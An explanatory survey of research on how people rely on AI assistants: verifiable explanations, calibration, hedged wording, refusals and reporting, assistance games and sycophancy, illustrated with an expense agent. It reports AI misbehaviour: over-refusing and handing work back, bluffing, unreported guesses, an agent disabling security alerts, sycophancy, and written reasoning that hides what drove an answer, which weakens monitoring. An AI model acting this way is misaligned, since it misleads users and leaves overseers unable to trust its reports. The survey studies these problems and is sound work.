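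In the earlier expense agent example, 5% of claims are wrong, each error costs $200, and the employee's time costs $40 an hour. We also assume that redoing a long claim takes half an hour and catches every error. The agent could explain its figures by marking where on each receipt it found the amount, or by listing the weight it gave each feature, such as 0.6 for the printed total, 0.3 for the merchant's name and 0.1 for the date.

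| What the employee does | Cost of time | Average cost of errors that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the claim unchecked | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Redoes the claim | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Checks the marked amounts in six minutes and catches 80% of errors | $4 | $2 | $6 |
| Checks the claim with the list of weights | $20 | $0 | $20 |

The marks make checking the employee's best choice. The weights may accurately describe the agent's method, but they don't show whether €48 is the right amount for the taxi. To find out, the employee has to read the receipts again, which is the same as redoing the claim. An employee who sees only the weights therefore does best to approve the claim without checking it.

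The account also predicts when explanations will make no difference. If the claim has a single receipt, the employee can read it at a glance, so a mark on it saves no time. The stakes matter too. If an error cost $2,000, approving the claim unchecked would cost $100 on average, so even an employee who had only the weights would redo it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes. Participants decided which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall.

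On small and medium mazes, the line showing the AI's path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving the AI's answer alone, since people had to trace it square by square. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. In a small trial, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

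The predictions held up fairly well, although the researchers had also expected the line to help on medium mazes. But every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visible flaw, which is seldom true elsewhere. If the expense agent misreads a smudged 3 as an 8, its explanation can still have no visible flaw.

### Explanations that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares two explanations that use highlighted text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme.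 The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. The person can only discover this by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

The film example fits Durán and Pozzi's objection that seeing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. Feature lists and highlights can still expose a gross error, as when a system that looks for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often gives a credible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. A user who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

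Even a poor AI is useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can use its answer in those cases and their own judgement in the rest, and they will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the team failed to do so 21 times, and the three teams that succeeded did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted them, which weakens this evidence. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment that Bansal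 and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among those in which the team did not beat the AI. The maze experiments are better evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took.

Many answers can be only partly verified, if at all, and this limits how much any explanation can help. A line that crosses a wall shows that the AI's path is wrong, but another path to the same exit may exist. If the question were which of three exits was nearest, a line to one of them would not be enough, but the shortest paths to all three would be. With the expense agent, the employee can check an amount against the marked receipt, but if the agent reports that no email in the inbox affects the claim, no single email can prove this. Nobody can verify in advance whether a prisoner will reoffend after release.

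Fok and Weld therefore think an explanation's *faithfulness* is largely irrelevant to a single decision. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A mathematical proof can convince a reader even if the mathematician first guessed the result. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

### The written reasoning of language models

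Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text. The reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like a full explanation.

Researchers have tested the faithfulness of written reasoning in two main ways. One is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The other is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

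*Lie to Me* (2026) summarises research on whether models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what influenced the answer. One study found that three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without this training, but it tested them only with hints about the user's opinion. Faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so a single score for a model can mislead. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models can still give unfaithful explanations.

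Such models often write out their working before giving the user an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies differences between the working and the answer in models that anyone can download. According to *Lie to Me*, other researchers found that the working may be more faithful than the answer. A user who reads only the justification in the answer may therefore be reading the less faithful account.

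Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it isn't faithful in the strict sense. If the expense agent writes "The scan is unreadable, so I will assume €40," the employee has an excellent reason to check that receipt. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the agent could read every scan, because it may have guessed without saying so.

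*Lie to Me* distinguishes a model's faithfulness from its *monitorability*, which is how well someone who reads the model's reasoning can detect what it is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. Monitorability also differs sharply between families of models, so an employee who has learned to spot trouble in one agent's reasoning can't assume that the same signs will appear after the company switches to another.

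An explanation's faithfulness matters most when the employee is making a decision about the agent rather than about one claim. If the agent shows how forty amounts add up, the employee can check the sum, no matter how the agent arrived at it. But whether to let the agent file next month's claims alone depends on how it works, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead the employee about that.

### Remedies and what they cost

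Since people often don't examine explanations, some researchers have tried to make them think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's, or click to see it. The results of these three versions did not differ significantly, so the last column of the table combines them.

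| Share of answers | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals it got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the table, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once.

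Asking for the person's own answer first also takes time, since they have to do the task before they get any help. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite research in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident. They also cite studies of radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's opinion and then made too little use of it, although the AI was more accurate. For an expense claim, the employee would have to fill in the form before the agent did, which would leave little reason to have the agent.

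In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the system more complex when it forced them to think. On the meals the AI got wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who chose the best replacement on those meals rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Another remedy is for the AI to stop recommending answers. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that AI systems behave like Bluster and that people would decide better with one like Prudence, because they would not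 fix on a single answer.

One way to build such a system is to calculate the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, this is

log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the employee wonders whether a dinner was private. If 60% of private dinners and 20% of business dinners fall on a weekend, a weekend date has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1. If 10% of private dinners and 40% of business dinners take place near a client's office, that location has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. If the date and location are independent within each kind of dinner, the weights add up to −0.3, which is slight evidence that the dinner was for business. The employee sees both weights and can ignore one they know is irrelevant.

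Le and colleagues tested this approach by asking people whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation, made better decisions than people who saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. They over-relied less, but under-relied slightly more. Another group, who saw the evidence for the AI's prediction but not the prediction itself, under-relied significantly more than those who saw the evidence on all three prices.

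Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer the easier option. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100, only three preferred Bluster, the adviser that gives recommendations, but they were choosing from descriptions and had not used either adviser. Miller recommends giving people the evidence for and against when a decision is fairly important, comes up rarely and leaves time to think. This might suit an employee deciding whether to claim for a dinner that was partly private, but not one claiming routine taxi fares.

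The AI can also give people sources to check and let them draw their own conclusions. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, some people saw the AI's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. On the sentences the AI was least sure about, they were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong.

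Leaving out the verdict therefore leads to some under-reliance, though less than another design Jain and colleagues tried, in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. People did not over-rely on that design, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. This is a reason for caution about Miller's proposal, although two opposed arguments are not quite the same as evidence for and against.

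The effect of sources on speed is harder to judge. People rated about 25 sentences an hour without help and about 15 with the quotations, but those given the quotations rated only the more difficult sentences. The results concern accuracy, so they also don't show whether people liked having to reach their own verdict.

The benefit did not last. By a later round, participants' fact-checking accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help to users' skill.

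## How should an AI communicate its confidence and its limits?

An employee with forty receipts to check would save most of that work if the expense agent flagged the three amounts it was unsure of. An explanation helps with one figure at a time at best, while a statement of confidence can show the employee which figures need checking. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong and the employee acts on its doubts. In many experiments, one or the other condition has not been met.

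### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three agents each read the amounts on ten receipts and get seven right. Agent A states 70% confidence in every amount. Agent B states 100% confidence in five amounts, all of which are right, and 40% in the other five, two of which are right. Agent C states 99% confidence in the seven it gets right and 95% in the three it gets wrong.

A and B are calibrated because their confidence matches how often they are right, while C is overconfident. As in the reliability tests, the discrimination score is the share of the 21 right–wrong pairs (7 × 3) in which the right answer had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

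| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 100% for five, 40% for five | Yes | 0.86 |
| C | 99% for the seven right, 95% for the three wrong | No | 1.00 |

Agent A's confidence is exactly right on average and gives no clue which three amounts are wrong.

Suppose a check costs $1 and always reveals an error, and a missed error costs $10. A check is worth making when the chance of an error is above 10%. With Agent A, the employee has to check all ten amounts, which costs $10. With Agent B, the employee checks only the five doubtful amounts and finds all three errors for $5. With Agent C, an employee who takes the confidence figures at face value believes that no amount has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, so they check nothing and lose $30 to the three missed errors.

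A person can use discrimination to decide which answers to check first, and calibration to decide when to stop. Calibration is easier to do without when the person can see results. After a few claims, the employee will notice that Agent C's "95%" amounts are the wrong ones, and can then check just those three for $3. Experience won't help the employee find errors this way with Agent A, because Agent A's confidence doesn't distinguish right amounts from wrong ones.

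A single published accuracy figure has the same weakness as Agent A. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. The pilots made more accurate decisions with continually updated confidence values than with one overall figure for the system's reliability. But an AI that states its confidence in each answer may still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as the agents in the trivia tournaments were.

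### What models know and what people think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and these probabilities often distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. They showed 301 people answers that three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) gave to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

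The models' internal confidence had a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the exam questions, these people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed high, medium or low confidence, in three lengths. People believed the more confident explanations more, as one would hope, but they also believed the longer ones more. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57). Both scores are close to chance, probably in part because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

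Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could therefore help people judge its answers just by matching its wording to its internal confidence.

However, people's answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they had no better one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly attributes a disappointing result by Zhang and colleagues to people struggling with the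 same cases as the AI.

Showing the AI's confidence worked better in other experiments. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's confidence levels relied on it more appropriately, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the study of beer reviews by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either party alone. Most people can form their own opinion about a beer review but not about a college physics question. Stated confidence probably helps most when people have another way to judge the answer, such as their own knowledge, time to look things up or, in the employee's case, the receipt.

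### Words, colours and ranges

Words are a natural way for a chatbot to express doubt, but similar phrases can have very different effects on how much people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few speakers would intend the 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain".

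*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in 2023 on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four. Half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, opened with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") for some participants and with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems...") for others.

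| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedging raised people's accuracy, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The changes with impersonal hedging were too small to be sure of. The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't show which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the AI in general. That wariness helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

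As with explanations, user ratings are a poor guide to which wording helps, because the wording that helped most also made people least keen to use the system. Overconfident wording can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), that confidence rose and fell with the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after people stopped using the AI, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

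Designers have also tried colouring the less certain parts of an answer. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a version that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual, and found its accuracy easier to check. The effects on people's behaviour look less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks at three scales. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. Marks on the relations that the answer asserted led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves. A single mark for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

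One possible reason for the first result is that marking a few words makes all the others look safe. Benk and Sokol cite another study of visual cues, by Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues (2026), which covered personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Its title begins *More is not better* and mentions the "fragility" of trust calibration.

How an AI shows its uncertainty also matters. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) tested ways of marking uncertainty in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease with 37 members of the public and 10 specialists. Graded shading helped people recognise the model's limits, whereas marks that showed only whether uncertainty was present temporarily raised their confidence. A yes-or-no mark leaves out most of the ranking from less to more certain that makes confidence useful. *Guided By AI* (2024) found that, in a task on forecasting college admissions, showing the model's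 uncertainty helped people use its predictions appropriately when uncertainty was low. It had no significant effect on their trust when uncertainty was high, which is when they would need that help most.

When the answer is a quantity, the AI can give a range. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, built a tool for gig drivers, who work for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash and can't see how demand will move. It estimated what a driver would earn in each hour of the week and recommended the best hours to work. The 51 drivers in the study used it over time, with one of four displays:

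- average earnings for the whole week
- average earnings for each day
- a range for the week and for each hour, from a bad outcome (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th)
- the same ranges with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn"

Showing ranges raised drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible. Daily figures and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. Both trust and willingness also depended on how accurate drivers thought the estimates had been. These results are tentative because there were only about 13 drivers per display, and greater willingness to rely on a tool is good only if its estimates are accurate.

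Hedging lowered reliance among Kim and colleagues' participants but raised it among the drivers. A driver with rent to pay can plan around the bad-week figure, whereas "I'm not sure" doesn't help someone answer a medical question. A range is also easy to check, because if the percentiles are right, earnings should fall between the two figures in about eight hours out of ten.

### Why models are overconfident

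All of these displays depend on the model having sensible confidence, and several stages of its development make that harder. A model first learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that even a well-calibrated model will state some falsehoods after this stage, because arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, follow no rule. Developers' later training reduces these errors but also makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

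Part of a model's later training rewards answers that people like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a model more for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to how models are tested. They compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

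Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses one point (k = 1), a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If it loses nine points (k = 9), the model should be more than 90% sure. Under ordinary marking, Agents A, B and C all score 7 out of 10. With a one-point penalty, A and C still answer everything and score 7 − 3 = 4. B leaves its five doubtful answers blank and scores 5, so the highest score goes to the agent whose confidence is the most useful to the employee.

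Kalai and colleagues want this kind of change made to the existing benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, because they think adding separate tests for invented facts would not be enough. The proposal is sensible, but it would not remove the pressure from users. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment liked the hedging system less even though it helped them.

It is also unclear how much of the problem incentives explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes doing so by asking a model about obscure papers that exist and about papers that don't. The model can recall about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs, so a difference in its behaviour would have to come from something other than what it knows. The distinction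 matters because a model that lacks facts needs a search tool, while one that has learned to bluff needs different training.

By 2026, reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that newer models had improved more in calibration than in discrimination, so a recent agent may be more like Agent A than Agent C.

### Asking before guessing

An agent should also use its confidence to decide when to ask a question. If it can't tell whether a dinner was private, it can ask the employee, who can answer in seconds what no receipt shows. As with checks, asking is worthwhile when guessing would do more harm on average than the interruption.

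Suppose a wrongly claimed dinner costs $30 to sort out and an interruption costs $2 of the employee's time. An agent that is 80% sure should ask, because guessing would cost $6 on average. One that is 95% sure should guess and mention it in its report, because guessing would cost $1.50 on average. Agent A, which is 70% sure of everything, would ask about all forty receipts, and the employee would soon do the claim by hand or tell it to stop asking. An agent can also interrupt less often by reading the receipts first and then asking its questions together.

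Even good questions from an AI have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves and respected the answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

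People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reading the replies (55 seconds against 81). They accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52% against 39%), and also more of the correct ones (76% against 61%). Some of this is reasonable, because the questions made the replies fit their preferences better. But when a question had covered the part of the reply containing the error, people named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. They seem to have taken a question about a topic as a sign that the assistant would handle that topic correctly.

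The agent can still ask, but it could set the requirement beside its answer ("needed within 7 days, arrives in 14") so that the employee can see the conflict at a glance.

### Warnings and refusals

A warning about a known weakness helps a person decide what to check before any error occurs. For example, an employee who reads "This agent misreads about one handwritten amount in five" knows to check the handwritten lines of a claim. A general warning such as "This agent can make mistakes" helps little, because it applies equally to every line.

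General figures about accuracy can backfire. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a study where any statement of an AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even a stated accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no decisions, which is no better than chance. Experience can correct this to some extent, since Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than the confidence it stated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that warning people that an AI's confidence is unreliable has drawbacks as well as benefits. One risk is that people will stop using the confidence figures altogether, even when the figures still rank the answers correctly, as Agent C's do.

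Too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to real ones. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can make this worse unless it also gets better at telling its mistakes from its correct work. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 amounts for an employee, gets 5% of them wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong amounts and 10% of the right ones. The employee sees 135 flags, and 40 of them (30%) mark real errors. Then an update cuts the error rate to 1% but leaves the flagging rates unchanged. Now only 8 of the 107 flags, about one in 13, mark real errors. To keep the share at 30%, the agent would have to flag only about 2% of the right amounts instead of 10%.

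An AI can also give fewer warnings by warning only the people who need it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring a constant stream of such information can add to workload. It describes a system that gave cues only when it detected that a person was trusting the machine too much or too little, which improved the team's performance. But the system has to infer trust from behaviour, which is difficult because an employee who approves a claim in ten seconds may be trusting the agent too much or may already have checked the card statement.

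A refusal is the strongest warning an agent can give, and the reason given for it determines what the employee can do next. If the agent says only "I can't file this claim", the employee can try again or give up. If it adds "because the hotel bill is €90 more than the card payment", they can send a corrected bill, explain the difference or file the claim themselves. An agent that refuses whenever a receipt is faded hands the work back to the employee and teaches them to reword requests until it complies. Tests of refusal, like the test of impossible engineering problems, therefore need sound tasks as well as flawed ones, because an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the flawed ones.

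### Reporting what was done

When the agent finishes the job, the employee needs to know what it did and what it left out. If it reports, "I read 37 of the 40 receipts, couldn't open three, and assumed €40 for the airport taxi," the employee knows which four items to check. Without those details, they have to recheck everything or trust the total. The study of overclaiming showed that a report that mentions no gaps is weak evidence that there were none.

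A report can also fail by being too long. A list of all forty receipts, with a sentence on how the agent read each one, would make the three it couldn't open easy to miss, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the extra length would still make the employee more confident. The agent should put the exceptions first and make the full record available to anyone who wants to audit the claim.

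The software around the agent can produce part of this report. It can record which files the agent opened, compare them with the files in the folder, and list the unopened ones. That list would be right even if the agent's own account were wrong, though the agent may have misread a file it opened. But only the agent can disclose that it guessed the taxi fare.

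## What does it take for a person and an AI to share a goal?

An expense agent could read every receipt correctly and report honestly on its work, but still not do what the employee needs because it is pursuing a different goal. Suppose it tries to have as few claims rejected as possible, so it leaves out four taxi fares that have no receipts and says so in its report. The employee would rather claim the fares and risk a query from the finance office.

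Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes what researchers call alignment as the challenge of getting an AI to do what its user wants, and notes that it concerns the AI's motives rather than its knowledge or morality. An aligned AI may still fail because it lacks the ability, and an AI that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

To share a person's goal, an AI has to know what the person wants. The agent that dropped the taxi fares may never have found out. What the person wants must also be the AI's *working aim*, the result its behaviour actually serves. An agent fails this requirement if it has evidence that a dinner was private but calls it a business expense because the employee seems to hope so. Nobody else's interest may override the person's either, as would happen if an agent passed over the hotel that suited the employee for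 one that paid the agent's maker a commission. Meeting these requirements could be what purpose and benevolence, as grounds for trust, mean for an AI.

### Knowing what the person wants

Instructions leave a lot unsaid. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Spelling out the goal in more detail doesn't always help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

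"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes that the machine should start out uncertain about the goal and learn it. Its model, now usually called an *assistance game*, has two players, a human H and a robot R. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that describes what H wants. H knows θ. R has only probabilities for its possible values, which it revises as it watches what H does. R's objective is always to get as much reward for H as it can. A robot that sees somebody reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee itself.

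Because both players gain when R learns what H values, H has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, H values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. H makes two items while R watches, and then R makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, H slightly prefers paperclips. If H considered only its own two items, it would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. R would conclude that H prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If H makes one of each instead, H loses 0.04 but shows R that it values the two about equally. R, if it knows that H may be teaching, then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51 instead of 47.84.

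Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to act differently than usual to communicate what they want. For example, an employee might teach an AI expense agent more by sorting three awkward receipts in front of it than by sorting thirty ordinary ones.

When an agent is unsure what a person wants, asking can also be better than acting. Suppose the agent finds that the hotel for the employee's next trip offers a cheaper rate that doesn't allow changes. If the employee mainly wants to save money, switching is worth $60 to them. If they want to be free to change their plans, switching leaves them $140 worse off. The agent thinks there is a 75% chance that they mainly want to save money, and answering a question would take $2 worth of their time.

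| What the agent does | Employee wants to save (75%) | Employee wants flexibility (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the booking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Switches without asking | +$60 | −$140 | +$10 |
| Asks, then does as the employee says | +$58 | −$2 | +$43 |

An agent certain that the employee wanted to save money would switch at once. This agent is uncertain, so it does better to ask. Switching would help on average, but the employee can veto it in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than about 98.6% sure that the employee wants to save money.

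The agent can also learn from the employee's past behaviour. Suppose people who want flexibility pay extra for a refundable room 80% of the time, and people who want to save money do so 10% of the time. If the agent sees that the employee paid extra on the last trip, the probability that they want flexibility rises from 25% to about 73%. Switching without asking would now lose about $85 on average, while asking would still gain about $14.

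This reasoning assumes that people's choices and answers reveal what they want, but people make mistakes. The employee may have paid for the refundable room because the website had already ticked the box. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that people often settle for an option that seems good enough and choose differently when the same options are presented differently. If the employee gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the value of asking falls from the $43 in the table to $27. If they are wrong more than about 41% of the time, the agent would do better to switch without asking.

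A harder problem is that the model assumes θ is fixed from the start and known to H. An employee may not know how much they care about flexibility until they see the price difference, and may think about it only because the agent asks. An agent can also change a person's aims, like the app that persuaded the hiker to care only about speed. If the expense agent shows the employee only cheap hotels for a year, they may come to expect cheap hotels, and the agent will then appear to know exactly what they want. In a model with a fixed θ, this counts as successful learning.

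Real people can want an enormous number of things, but early studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons in a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build in the video game Minecraft without being told what they were building, with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Their results approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

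Language models have made part of the problem easier, because they learn a great deal about human values from their training text. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes a model that understands these values "fairly innately". That helps an agent guess that employees want their money back, but not whether a particular employee would rather claim four taxi fares without receipts or avoid an argument with the finance office.

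### When approval becomes the aim

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast an AI with a human employee, who has desires of their own. They argue that an AI's aims go wrong only because its designers cannot say exactly what they want, and that they could program in any goal they could specify. Developers of language models can't program in a goal even when they know what they want. They reward certain answers in training, and the model learns whatever habits earned the rewards, which may not be the ones the developers intended.

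Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what pleases them rather than what is true or useful, is the best-documented example. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, or collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and train the model to produce answers that score well. Suppose the employee asks whether an anniversary dinner counts as entertaining a client because a client stopped at the table to say hello. If people approve of "yes, that should be fine" slightly more often than "probably not", training will favour the first answer, whatever the company's rules are.

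In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters in the data developers use for training were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to imitate their ratings sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users noticed that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and users in a trial liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release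 measured sycophancy. User approval was a poor way to detect the problem because it had helped to cause it.

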